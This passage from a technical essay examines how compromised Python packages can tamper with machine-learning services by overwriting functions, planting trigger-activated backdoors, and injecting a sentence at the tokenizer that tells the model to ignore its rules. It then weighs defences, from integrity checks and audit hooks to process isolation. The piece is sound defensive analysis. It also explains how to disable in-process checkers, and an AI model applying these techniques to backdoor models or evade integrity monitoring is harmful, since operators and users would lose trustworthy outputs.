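The MLSys paper's examples remove those clues, but some would still look suspicious to a careful human or machine reader. The altered `forward` function compares its input with a list called `secret_values`, and the altered tokenizer adds an English sentence that permits a model to ignore its rules. An attacker could rename `secret_values`, but the comparison would still be odd.

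The softmax example is harder to spot, because the reviewer has to know about the defence against model theft that it defeats. A language model may be more likely to have information about that defence than the maintainer of a file-handling package, since researchers have published both the defence and the attack. But the model's input also includes the code's comments, which the attacker wrote and could use to mislead it.

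A model that can run code can also give the original function and its replacement the same inputs and compare the results. For the borderline picture described earlier, the two softmax functions would give "cat" very different probabilities. A legitimate speed improvement, such as one of Liger Kernel's, should agree with the original apart from small rounding differences. This test would not expose a backdoor that activates only on a secret trigger, because the two functions agree on every ordinary input. To catch that kind of backdoor, the reviewer has to read the code and notice the condition that checks for the trigger.

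A reviewer who has only the package can't tell whether a particular service relies on that defence against theft, so they can't be certain that the new softmax is harmful. But there is no obvious reason for a file-handling package to replace softmax, so its maintainers can ask the contributor to explain the change even if they can't identify the attack.

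## Can a running program tell that it has been altered?

Reviewers and scanners look for an overwrite in a package's code. Operators can also check whether the functions in a running service are still the ones that PyTorch and TorchVision defined.

### Comparing functions with trusted copies

The program below records PyTorch's global variables, imports the compromised `helper` package from the π example, and prints any name that now refers to a different object:

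```python
import torch
clean = dict(vars(torch))

import helper

for name, value in clean.items():
    if vars(torch).get(name) is not value:
        print(name)          # pi
```

This check covers only the top level of one module. PyTorch keeps softmax in another module, and methods such as `forward` belong to classes, so a fuller check must cover other modules and classes too. It must also inspect the contents of dictionaries, because code can change an entry while the name still refers to the same dictionary.

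Even then, the comparison would miss a function that another package had altered in place. A Python function keeps its instructions in an attribute called `__code__`, which other code can replace:

```python
def label():
    return "cat"

def other():
    return "dog"

saved = label
label.__code__ = other.__code__
print(label is saved)    # True
print(label())           # dog
```

A digest, or hash, of a function can reveal that the function has been altered if it covers everything that affects what the function does. A digest of the instructions alone would miss a change from `return 0.5` to `return 0.9`, because Python stores the numbers separately. The digest of TorchVision's `resize` also stays the same if an attacker replaces another function that `resize` calls, so that function needs its own digest.

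Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible for a running program to check whether it has been altered, because a compromised dependency can also overwrite the checking function and the trusted digests. For example, if the program calls `checker.is_intact()`, the assignment `checker.is_intact = lambda: True` makes every check succeed.

### What a checker gains by running first

A checker that runs before other packages can save its own references to the functions it needs, such as the one that calculates hashes. If a package later replaces `hashlib.sha256`, the checker still has the original.

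Startup hooks run before the service's own code, so operators would have to turn them off. The checker also has to import PyTorch before it can record PyTorch's functions, and that import runs any plugins that installed packages have registered. A compromised package could therefore alter PyTorch before the checker records anything. Operators can avoid this by calculating the trusted digests on a clean machine with the same versions of Python and PyTorch.

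A checker that runs first can still be altered later, because its variables are in the same memory as everything else. A package can reach them through the checker's module, or search for them with `gc.get_objects`, a standard function that lists objects Python is tracking. Storing the digests in a read-only dictionary doesn't help much. A participant in *Built-in security subsystem*, a discussion on Python's forum, points out that code can reach the writable dictionary underneath.

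Gao and colleagues are therefore right that a check inside the process cannot guarantee that the service is intact. But "infeasible" is too strong if the aim is only to catch some attacks. An attacker has to know that a checker exists to disable it, and the service's code may be private. The code added to disable the checker would also give reviewers more to notice. In the `semantic-types` case, comparing the `Keypair` class before and after the import would have revealed the replaced methods, unless the attacker had prepared for such a check.

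Operators also have to repeat the comparison, because a package may not overwrite anything until the program calls one of its functions. They need to record legitimate replacements too, or the checker will keep reporting them.

### Python's audit hooks

Python can report certain operations as they happen. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) proposed audit hooks, which are functions that the interpreter calls when a program opens a file, imports a module, connects to another computer or performs another listed operation. A hook receives the name of the event and some details. It can log the event, stop the operation by raising an exception, or end the program. Python has had audit hooks since version 3.8 and offers no function for removing one.

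Dower considered that an attacker might overwrite the auditing system itself. One rejected design put the auditing functions in a new module called `audit`, which an attacker could have replaced with a dummy using a single line in a `.pth` file. The functions are in `sys` instead, because a program needs so much of that module that a working substitute is much harder to write.

Assigning to a module's variable does not trigger a hook, as this example shows:

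```python
import math
import sys

sys.addaudithook(lambda event, args: print(event))
math.pi = 3.0            # no event
open("/dev/null")        # open
```

Python's *Audit events table* for version 3.11 has no event for overwriting a module's variable or function. The closest event is `object.__setattr__`, which Dower's proposal describes as a way to detect monkey patching. According to the proposal, Python raises it when code changes an object's class or any attribute of a class, so replacing the `forward` method on a model's class would raise it.

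In practice, Python reports less than that. Python's *Add documentation of undocumented audit events* limits the event to "certain sensitive attribute assignments". One of Python's own tests, in the copy published as Chromium's *audit tests*, changes a class's name and parent class, replaces its `__init__` method and adds a new attribute. The expected events include the new name and parent, but not the replaced method or the added attribute.

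| Operation | Does Python raise an audit event? |
|---|---|
| `torch.pi = 3.0` | No |
| Replacing a module in `sys.modules` | No |
| Replacing an ordinary method of a class | No |
| Replacing a function's `__code__` | Yes |
| Getting a caller's stack frame with `sys._getframe` | Yes |
| Looking up a compiled function through `ctypes` | Yes |

Audit hooks can report the steps that the MLSys paper's Python examples use to reach local variables, but not the overwriting of global variables and functions. The stack-frame event also has many harmless causes. For example, Python's `logging` module looks up frames to record which line of code produced a message.

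Malicious code may also get around the hooks. Python's documentation change *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* (2022) warns that such code can "trivially disable or bypass hooks" that a program adds from Python. *Built-in security subsystem* quotes a longer version of the warning, which advises adding security-sensitive hooks from C before the interpreter starts, and removing or closely monitoring modules such as `ctypes`.

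vstinner (2021), a Python core developer who had asked for clearer documentation, compared audit events to a game of whack-a-mole. They cover a list of operations that somebody thought worth reporting, so an attacker can look for one that isn't on it. Overwriting a global variable is one such operation. Dower and Heimes (2019), in *Auditing Hooks and Security Transparency for Python*, likewise present the hooks as only one part of a complete security system.

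### Admitting only listed code

*PEP 578* also added a hook that can inspect each code file before Python imports it. The hook could refuse any file whose digest is not on an approved list. Operators can set this hook only from C, and any attempt to set a second one fails.

*SBOM.EXE* (Sharma, Wittlinger and colleagues, 2024) presents and tests a similar system for Java. Before the program goes into service, the tool lists the permitted classes with a digest of each. The list includes Java's standard library, the program itself and all its dependencies. Because Java programs also generate some classes while they run, the tool runs the program's tests and adds any classes that appear. A watchdog component then checks each class as the live program loads it, and stops the program if the class is missing from the list or has a different digest.

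Generated classes can differ slightly between runs even when they do the same thing. Java might call a class `$Proxy21` in one run and `$Proxy14` in the next. The tool replaces such names with a fixed word and sorts the contents before calculating the digest.

The researchers reproduced attacks on three critical vulnerabilities, and the watchdog stopped all three. One was Log4Shell, a flaw in a popular logging library that let an attacker make a program download and run a malicious class by sending it a line of text. The researchers also tried the watchdog on three ordinary programs: PDFBox, which edits PDF files; Ttorrent, which downloads files; and GraphHopper, which plans routes.

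| Program | Classes on the list | False alarms at first | Extra time including warm-up | Extra time after warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDFBox | 43,152 | 4 | 24.1% ± 29.2 | 1.0% ± 2.9 |
| Ttorrent | 26,119 | 11 | 6.5% ± 46.8 | 0.2% ± 6.7 |
| GraphHopper | 49,260 | 5 | 48.7% ± 40.6 | 0.0% ± 19.6 |

An extra test that generated the missing classes removed the false alarms for PDFBox. Ttorrent needed an extra test and new copies of its dependencies, because the public versions did not match the ones the researchers ran. GraphHopper remained only partly compatible because one of its dependencies gives some generated classes random names, which can't be listed in advance.

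The time measurements are too imprecise to establish the exact overhead. The paper's text also gives the overhead including warm-up as above 50% for all three programs, which contradicts its table. The general pattern is still plausible, because the watchdog does most of its work when a program first loads its classes. A service that runs for weeks would incur most of the overhead only once.

The program stops before running an unlisted class, so that class cannot interfere with the watchdog. But the list allows everything in a listed dependency, including any malicious code present when the operators made the list. A Python version would also allow an approved `helper/__init__.py`, which could then change `torch.pi` without loading more code.

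### Checking the wrapper before each answer

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* proposes a defence called TIF-BAH (Template Integrity Filter with Behavioral Attestation Header), which checks only the wrapper around the model. The filter hashes the wrapper's text each time the model runs and compares the result with a trusted digest. If the two differ, the program falls back to a neutral output. The header adds a log entry to each answer, recording which version of the wrapper produced it. After an attack, operators could use the log to find the affected answers.

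In the researchers' test, the filter blocked the altered wrapper. They report that accuracy fell by less than one percentage point and response time rose by less than 0.5%. The time figure is an estimate for the defence, based on their measurements of the attack, which does the same hashing.

The filter ignores comments and differences in spacing, so that harmless edits don't cause false alarms. This is risky for a wrapper written in Python, where the spaces at the start of a line can change what the program does:

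```python
# Version 1
if approved:
    log(answer)
    send(answer)

# Version 2
if approved:
    log(answer)
send(answer)
```

Version 2 sends every answer, approved or not. The published procedure removes the spaces at the start of each line before hashing, so both versions would have the same digest. Operators can avoid the problem by hashing the file exactly as it is.

The researchers acknowledge that the filter cannot help if the trusted digest came from a malicious wrapper. Neither the filter nor a signature on the wrapper would detect a dependency that overwrites `forward`.

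### Inspecting the process from outside

A checker in a separate process avoids the main weakness of the built-in checks, because a package in the photo service can't simply overwrite another program's functions. Gao and colleagues mention using a background program to inspect the service's memory, but dismiss the idea as "overly complicated". Python's newer debugging features make parts of this inspection easier.

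Python 3.14 lets an outside tool run a script in a live program. Galindo Salgado, Wozniski and Stojanovic designed this interface for debuggers in *PEP 768* (2024). An operator calls `sys.remote_exec` with the ID of the target process and the path of a script. Python writes the path into the target's memory and sets a flag, and the target's interpreter runs the script when it next reaches a safe point. The operator doesn't have to restart the program or add a checker to it in advance.

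However, the script runs inside the suspect interpreter. Python's *Remote debugging attachment protocol* describes the method as a way for tools to "inject and execute" a script within a running process. If the script imports PyTorch, it gets the service's shared copy, which is the copy the operator wants to examine. But it also gets the service's copies of `print`, `hashlib` and everything else it uses, any of which a compromised package may have replaced.

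The target process's audit hooks can block a script sent with `sys.remote_exec`, and the function doesn't report whether the script ran, so operators should treat a missing result as a failed check. When they don't need the remote debugging interface, they can turn it off by setting the environment variable `PYTHON_DISABLE_REMOTE_DEBUG`.

Reading the service's memory from a separate process gives stronger protection, because the checking code stays outside the service. On Linux, a program can do this with the `process_vm_readv` system call, though it usually needs administrator rights or a special permission. Since Python 3.12, the interpreter has included a table that helps outside tools find its main data structures. A checker could start from that table, follow the addresses to PyTorch's module and then to the module's dictionary, and read the number stored under `pi`. It would not call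 any of the service's functions, so overwriting them would not mislead it.

Some profilers, tools that measure where a program spends its time, already read memory in this way. One called py-spy lists the functions a program is running and the source file of each. If a package had wrapped `forward` in Python code, a listing taken during a request could show a function from that package's file between the service's functions and the model's. `functools.wraps` doesn't change the name or file that the profiler reads, so it would not hide the wrapper. The listing would not show a changed value such as `torch.pi`.

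Checking a whole process is much harder than producing such a listing. Objects have different addresses in each run, so hashing the raw memory would be useless. Since version 3.11, Python has also sped up programs by changing functions' instructions as they run, so even a function that nobody has tampered with may differ in memory from its original form. The data can change during the check unless the checker pauses the service. The checker can also read customers' pictures and any passwords in memory, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

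"Overly complicated" seems a fair description of checking everything in memory. A tool that examined only the few functions that run between a customer's upload and the returned label would be a smaller project, but neither Gao and colleagues nor Galindo Salgado and colleagues report building one.

### Comparing answers with a clean copy

Operators can also test the service from the outside by sending the same inputs to it and to a copy without the compromised package, then comparing the results. A copy built from the same lock file will probably contain the same overwrite and give the same wrong answers. Operators could instead compare against results saved before the last update, or against a version of the model that runs without Python.

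Testing a program with inputs whose correct outputs are known works well for changes that affect every request. Suppose a photo service should shrink pictures from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 256 by 256 with area averaging, but an attacker has switched it to nearest neighbour. The operators can give the shrinking code a picture made of one-pixel columns that alternate between black and white. Area averaging turns it an even grey, while nearest neighbour turns it entirely black or entirely white. For a language model, they can compare the tokens produced from a test message with those from a clean tokenizer. If an attacker is adding a sentence to every message, one test message would reveal it.

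A backdoor with a secret trigger is much harder to find. The table shows the chance that a million random pictures include at least one with the trigger, if each pixel value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255:

| Values in the trigger | Possible combinations | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 65,536 | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 16,777,216 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 4,294,967,296 | 0.02% |

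The operators would need about 3 billion pictures to have a 50% chance of finding a four-value trigger. At 100 pictures a second, that would take almost a year, and an attacker could make the search hopeless by adding a fifth value.

Repeating real requests on a clean copy is more promising, because the attacker has to send the trigger to use the backdoor. A separate server could record each picture before it reaches the service, send it to the clean copy and compare the two answers. Checking every request would roughly double the computation needed to run the model, and the operators would have to handle customers' pictures on a second system.

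The operators could reduce the work by checking a random 1% of requests. An attacker who used the trigger once would have a 99% chance of escaping notice. If the attacker used it 300 times, the operators would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one answer that didn't match.

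## Can packages be kept from writing to one another?

An operating system keeps processes from changing each other's memory, so operators can protect a model by running less trusted packages in a separate process. Python has no such barrier between packages that share a process. Its developers have considered several, but most would only prevent accidental overwrites. Researchers have built stronger barriers that need special hardware or modified software.

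### Preparing pictures in a separate process

The photo service could open and shrink pictures in one process and run the model in another. In this sketch, the model's process sends an upload to a second Python installation and gets a small picture back:

```python
import subprocess
import torch

def shrink(upload):
    result = subprocess.run(
        ["/srv/decoder/bin/python", "shrink.py"],
        input=upload, capture_output=True, timeout=5, check=True,
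    )
    return torch.frombuffer(
        bytearray(result.stdout), dtype=torch.uint8
    ).reshape(256, 256, 3)
```

A busy service would keep the second process running instead of starting it for each picture. TorchVision imports Pillow, so the model's process must avoid importing either package. The developers can do all the resizing in the second process and use `torch.export` to save the model in a form that PyTorch loads without TorchVision.

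A compromised Pillow can then no longer reach PyTorch's functions or the weights, provided the developers avoid some mistakes:

- If both processes use the same `site-packages` folder, a startup hook in Pillow runs in both.
- Python's `multiprocessing` module sends objects as pickles, and a malicious pickle can run code in the process that loads it. The sketch accepts only raw bytes, and `reshape` raises an error unless there are exactly 196,608 of them.
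- On Linux, `multiprocessing` can create a process by copying the current one, and did so by default until Python 3.14. If the model is already in memory, the copy includes its weights.
- If both processes run under the same user account, one may be able to edit the other's files or, depending on the system's settings, read its memory.

Even a careful separation stops only some of the attacks in the MLSys paper. The table assumes that the compromised package runs only in the process that prepares pictures or text:

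| Attack | Does separation stop it? |
|---|---|
| Replacing `forward` | Yes, but the package can still react to a trigger |
| Adding text at the tokenizer | No, if the tokenizer runs in that process |
| Switching to a weaker way of shrinking pictures | No |
| Replacing softmax | Yes |
| Hiding the weights in replies | Yes |

Separation protects the model's weights better than its answers. The package still receives every upload, so it can react to a trigger. When a picture contains the attacker's pattern, the package can return a stored photograph of a dog instead. The model then correctly labels that photograph "dog", and the attacker gets the same result as with a backdoor in `forward`.

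The model's process can check the size and format of a picture it receives, but those checks don't show whether the picture matches the upload. Operators could test this by shrinking a sample of uploads with an unrelated library and comparing the results. For text, the model's process could check the tokens by turning them back into words with code that a compromised tokenizer can't overwrite.

Separation also does nothing about a compromised package that the model's process still needs. Moving Pillow out leaves PyTorch's own dependencies where they were.

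Melara, Liu and Freedman object in *Pyronia* (2019) that developers may struggle to divide a program cleanly, and that sending data between processes is much slower than calling a function. Neither is a serious problem for the photo service. At one gigabyte per second, the shrunken picture takes about 0.2 milliseconds to transfer. Dividing the model itself would add far more delay, because its layers exchange large arrays many times per request.

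### Python's abandoned sandboxes

Python once included a module called `rexec` that ran untrusted code with restricted access. Its developers disabled it in Python 2.3 because it had security holes they couldn't easily fix, and removed it in Python 3.0.

Victor Stinner, the core developer who later compared audit events to whack-a-mole, tried again with a project called pysandbox. He abandoned it in 2013 and called it broken by design. Python's introspection features, which let a program examine its own objects, offered too many ways out. For example, this line starts from an empty tuple and lists classes from all over the program:

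```python
().__class__.__base__.__subclasses__()
```

Stinner had closed many such routes, but the restrictions made the sandbox hard to use for real programs. He also pointed out that its security depended on more than 126,000 lines of C code in the interpreter, where a single bug could let code escape.

Isolating machine-learning packages from one another would be even harder. A sandbox can deny untrusted code access to nearly everything, but TorchVision needs PyTorch's functions and arrays to work.

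### Subinterpreters

One process can run several Python interpreters, each with its own `sys.modules`. If `helper` ran in a second interpreter, `torch.pi = 3.0` would change only that interpreter's copy of PyTorch. Python 3.14 added a standard module for creating these subinterpreters:

```python
from concurrent import interpreters

interp = interpreters.create()
interp.exec("import numpy")
```

A package with compiled parts has to support this, and in 2025 neither NumPy nor PyTorch did. Developers can test their own versions by running the code above, which raises an `ImportError` if a package lacks support. A participant in the discussion *PEP 795 revamped* described progress on support as "kind of stalled".

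The photo service could in principle run Pillow in a second interpreter and PyTorch in the main one. But this would offer less protection than a second process, with similar overhead. Sending an object between interpreters typically means pickling and copying it, according to EuroPython's *Immutability*, the description of a 2026 conference talk.

Python subinterpreters share the process's memory, open files and permissions, so compiled code in one can change data in another. They are therefore not a security boundary, although they can prevent accidental interference and would stop the simplest Python overwrites.

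### Making modules read-only

Instagram's engineers described Strict Modules in 2019. A developer marks a module as strict, and an analyser checks that importing it has no effects outside the module. Python then loads it as an object whose variables other code can't reassign. Meta, Instagram's owner, built Strict Modules into Cinder, its own version of Python, to make a very large program more reliable and quicker to start.

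The attacker would not mark `helper` as strict, so PyTorch would have to be marked strict to provide the protection. A strict-module analyser is designed to reject modules that load compiled libraries, read settings from the environment or call plugins when imported, and PyTorch does all three. Meta published Cinder without support for outside users. Strict Modules guard against careless programming, and compiled code can still change a strict module's memory.

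*PEP 726* (Kirpichev, 2023) proposed a smaller change for ordinary Python that would let a module define its own `__setattr__` function. Python would call this function whenever other code assigned to one of the module's variables, and the function could reject the assignment or check the new value first.

Developers can already do something similar by changing a module's class:

```python
import math
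import types

class ReadOnly(types.ModuleType):
    def __setattr__(self, name, value):
        raise AttributeError("read-only")

math.__class__ = ReadOnly

try:
    math.pi = 3.0
except AttributeError:
    print("blocked")         # blocked

vars(math)["pi"] = 3.0
print(math.pi)               # 3.0
```

The guard stops the plain assignment but not the write to the module's dictionary. Kirpichev's proposal deliberately left the same gap, because checking every access to that dictionary would have slowed Python down too much. Neither version protects methods, because replacing `forward` changes a class, not the module that contains it. According to Kirpichev, the existing workaround also makes reading a module's variables two to three times slower.

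*PEP 726* proposed a change to Python that would have allowed read-only module variables. A participant in the discussion said the aim was to prevent accidents, and that a "determined monkeypatcher" could still get around the protection. The Python Steering Council (2024) rejected the proposal, seeing no strong need for read-only module variables and worrying that the change would make Python harder to speed up and its behaviour more confusing.

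### Freezing objects

*PEP 795*, proposed in June 2025, would add a function called `freeze` that makes an object and everything it refers to immutable. Any later attempt to change them would raise an error. The announcement lists security among the benefits, but the guarantees it describes are against "unintended modifications".

How well freezing protects a package depends on how deep the freeze goes. Python's Steering Council has accepted `frozendict`, a dictionary whose entries can't change, but the values inside it can still be mutable, according to *PEP 814*. TorchVision could use a `frozendict` for the table that translates its resizing options into Pillow's codes. An attacker could then no longer edit the table's entries, but could still assign a different table to the same name.

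Several participants in the discussion of *PEP 795* objected that a deep freeze could spread too far. Freezing one object would also freeze its class, so if a library froze an object it had received, unrelated code that later tried to change the class would fail. That could help defenders, but `freeze` could also give a malicious package a new way to break a program, by freezing objects that other packages need to change. The first version of *PEP 795* warned that freezing an object that refers to global state, such as `sys.modules`, might accidentally freeze critical parts of the interpreter.

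A later version of the proposal focuses on sharing objects between subinterpreters, which had been its motivation from the start. This version lets a frozen function refer to a module through a stand-in, so that modules such as `random` can keep changing. Freezing a function might therefore not protect the names it looks up in other modules.

Compiled packages would have to add their own support for freezing, including checking whether an object is frozen before changing it. A participant in *PEP 795 revamped* showed a short C function that would need three checks, because other code could freeze the object while the function was running. A malicious extension could leave the checks out, so freezing would not be a security boundary either. Freezing would also preserve any overwrite that had already happened.

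EuroPython describes a prototype built on Python 3.15, but the proposal had not yet been accepted. A competing proposal, *PEP 805*, would let a module freeze itself to prevent monkey patching. An early attempt had trouble with lazy imports, which load a module only when the program first uses it. Python must then replace a placeholder in the importing module, which the freeze prevents.

### Pyronia and CAP-VMs

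Pyronia, a system Melara and colleagues built for small connected devices, gives individual Python functions permission to use files, devices and network addresses. A developer can specify, for example, that only `recognize_face()` may read `face.jpg`. When the program tries to open a file, the operating system pauses it and examines the functions currently running. It allows the request only if every running function named in the rules has permission.

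This would stop a package like `torchtriton` from reading private keys, but it would not stop `torch.pi = 3.0`, which involves no file, device or connection. Melara and colleagues tested Pyronia against monkey patching and changes to stack frames, and found that it could not prevent all of them. They had put the stack frames in protected memory, but Python kept the local variables in a separate dictionary outside it.

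Pyronia enforces a security boundary around files and connections, but it doesn't protect variables. In tests on three programs, it made each round of work two to three times slower and increased memory use by 13 to 70%. It needs a modified version of Linux and Python 2.7, which current versions of PyTorch don't support.

*CAP-VMs* (Sartakov, Vilanova and colleagues, 2022) isolates parts of a program with CHERI, a processor design that replaces ordinary memory addresses with capabilities. A capability records which range of memory the code may use and whether it may write there. Code can't forge a capability or extend its range, and the processor blocks any access it doesn't allow.

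The researchers put Python and PyCryptodome, a cryptography library with compiled parts, in separate compartments of the same process. Python passed data through controlled buffers, so the library couldn't write to the rest of Python's memory. With 32 KB buffers, encryption was 7% slower and decryption 12% slower. With 16-byte buffers, the overhead was about 100%, half of it from calls between the compartments.

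An image decoder would suit this arrangement, since it does a lot of work on each picture. But the boundary protects Python from a compiled library and does not separate Python packages from each other. If `helper` and PyTorch ran in the same interpreter, they would share a compartment. The tests ran on an experimental processor with CHERI support, which servers running PyTorch normally lack.

### Permissions for each variable in JavaScript

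Mir comes closest to controlling overwrites directly. It gives each JavaScript library permission to read, write or execute particular variables and functions outside itself (Vasilakis, Staicu and colleagues, 2021, *Preventing Dynamic Library Compromise on Node.js via RWX-Based Privilege Reduction*). For instance, a library that logs messages can be allowed to call `log.info` but not to replace it.

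To enforce this, Mir changes each library's code as the program loads it. The library receives wrapped versions of outside objects, and each wrapper checks the permissions before passing on a request. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, *Mir* (Vasilakis, Staicu and colleagues, 2020), an attacker tricks a library into assigning a new function to `log.info`, and the wrapper raises an error.

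Mir works out the permissions from each library's source code, so developers don't have to write them by hand. Vasilakis and colleagues tested Mir on more than 1,000 libraries. It stopped 61 of 63 attacks and slowed programs by 1.93%, and more than 99% of the libraries' legitimate accesses still worked.

Those attacks all exploited benign libraries by sending them malicious input. Mir excludes deliberately malicious libraries from its threat model because it derives each library's permissions from the library's own code. If `helper` already contains the line `torch.pi = 3.0`, a Python version of Mir would include write access to `torch.pi` in the permissions it generates for `helper`.

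The list of permissions would still help a reviewer. In the earlier tests on 50 libraries, Vasilakis and colleagues found an average of about 12 permissions per library, only 1.5 of them for writing. A reviewer could read the list in a minute and ask why a file-handling package needs to write to PyTorch. But Mir can't inspect or control compiled libraries, and most large machine-learning packages contain compiled code.

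LavaMoat, a widely used product, applies similar ideas. The developers of MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, created it to protect their software from malicious packages. It freezes JavaScript's built-in objects, then gives each package access only to the global variables and other packages listed in a policy file. LavaMoat can generate the policy automatically, and developers can review any new permissions when they update a package.

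A policy of this kind might have stopped the `event-stream` theft. The code that replaced `getKeys` was hidden in a barcode library, which has no obvious reason to use a package that handles private keys. But a policy generated after the attacker altered the library might have allowed that use. A package allowed to import another may also receive objects it can modify, so a policy limits overwriting but does not necessarily rule it out.

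It is easier to keep packages from writing to one another in JavaScript than in Python. A JavaScript program can permanently freeze an object with a standard function, and in strict mode a function can't read its caller's local variables. A Python version of this protection would have to block access to stack frames, writable module dictionaries and the other routes that defeated pysandbox.

The table compares how these options would deal with `helper` setting `torch.pi` to 3.0:

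| Option | Does it stop the change? | Main cost | Works with PyTorch today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process | Yes, if `helper` runs only there | Copying data, extra memory | Yes |
| Subinterpreter | Yes, for ordinary Python code | Copying most objects | Not as of 2025 |
| Read-only module class | Only a plain assignment | Variables 2–3 times slower to read | Partly, but may break imports |
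| Strict Modules | Yes, if PyTorch were strict | Adapting PyTorch, special runtime | No |
| PEP 795 | Perhaps, for ordinary Python code | Changes to many packages | No |
| Pyronia | No | Programs 2–3 times slower | No |
| CAP-VMs | Only with separate interpreters | 7–12% with 32 KB buffers | No |
| Mir | Yes, if a reviewer removes the permission | 1.93% slower | No, JavaScript only |

### Would a compiled language help?

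Gao and colleagues encourage developers of security-critical applications to move machine-learning packages to compiled languages, which offer more security features. For the attack on π, the benefit is clear. In Rust, a compiled language designed to prevent memory errors, the following program never runs:

```rust
use std::f64::consts::PI;

fn main() {
    PI = 3.0;    // the compiler rejects this line
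}
```

Rust also doesn't let code assign a new body to an existing function. A package can offer a variable that holds a function, but its author has to choose to do so.

Type safety helps less. It means the compiler checks what kind of value each function accepts and returns. This would catch the mistake in the MLSys paper's backdoor, which returns the number 1 where the service expects a list of scores. But the compiler would accept the misleading softmax, because it takes and returns an array of numbers, as the original does.

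These rules apply to code that the compiler checks. Rust lets programmers mark sections as `unsafe` and write to memory addresses directly, and C++ allows such writes anywhere. Libraries in the same process share its memory, whatever language they are written in. The malicious extension in *(A)iSpy* was a C++ library that altered gradients inside a compiled runtime.

Compiled programs are also open to a form of monkey patching, because compilation alone does not fix which function a program calls. On Linux, an environment variable called `LD_PRELOAD` makes the system load a chosen library first, and that library's functions can replace others with the same names. Melara and colleagues used this in Pyronia to wrap the standard functions for opening files and connections. An attacker who controls only one library may not be able to set the variable before the program starts.

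Developers can isolate part of a compiled program from the rest. Since 2021, Firefox has done this with several C and C++ libraries, including its spelling checker, by translating them into WebAssembly, a format that confines code to its own region of memory. As with the separate picture process, the browser still has to check what the library returns.

The main advantage of a compiled program would be that the live photo service could run without Python. PyTorch's core is already written in C++, and developers can export many models to run from a C++ program. A Python package could not then overwrite `forward` on the server, although it could still tamper with the model during export. The developers would have to rewrite the picture-handling code and check that it shrinks pictures the same way as before.

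That is a reasonable amount of work for a small service with a stable model. It would be much harder for a research team that changes its models every week, or for a service that depends on dozens of Python packages. Rewriting those packages in C++ would still leave them in the same process, where a malicious one could write to the others' memory.

### Installing fewer packages

Developers can reduce the risk without a new runtime by removing packages that the live service doesn't use, which also removes any startup hooks in those packages. Tools for training, testing and drawing charts can stay in a separate installation.

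Suppose an attacker had a 0.1% chance of compromising any given package within a year. If the chances were independent, a service with 305 packages would have a 26% chance of containing at least one compromised package, and a service with 20 would have a 2% chance. But attackers favour popular packages, so removing 285 obscure ones would probably reduce the risk by less than that.

PyTorch's maintainers declined to drop fsspec from its requirements, but operators can still try leaving it out. The `--no-deps` option makes pip install a package without its dependencies, and operators can then add only the ones the service needs. They have to test every feature they use, and repeat the tests after each update, because a missing package may cause an error only when a request reaches the code that imports it.

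To find candidates for removal, operators can send the service a range of typical requests and then run this code inside its process:

```python
import sys

loaded = {name.split(".")[0] for name in sys.modules}
print(sorted(loaded - sys.stdlib_module_names))
```

It prints the packages that the process has loaded, apart from Python's standard library. Malicious code could delete its own entry, so the list is useful for tidying up but not for detecting attacks. The list can also show that the separation is incomplete. For example, if `PIL` appears in the list for the model's process, something in that process is still importing Pillow.
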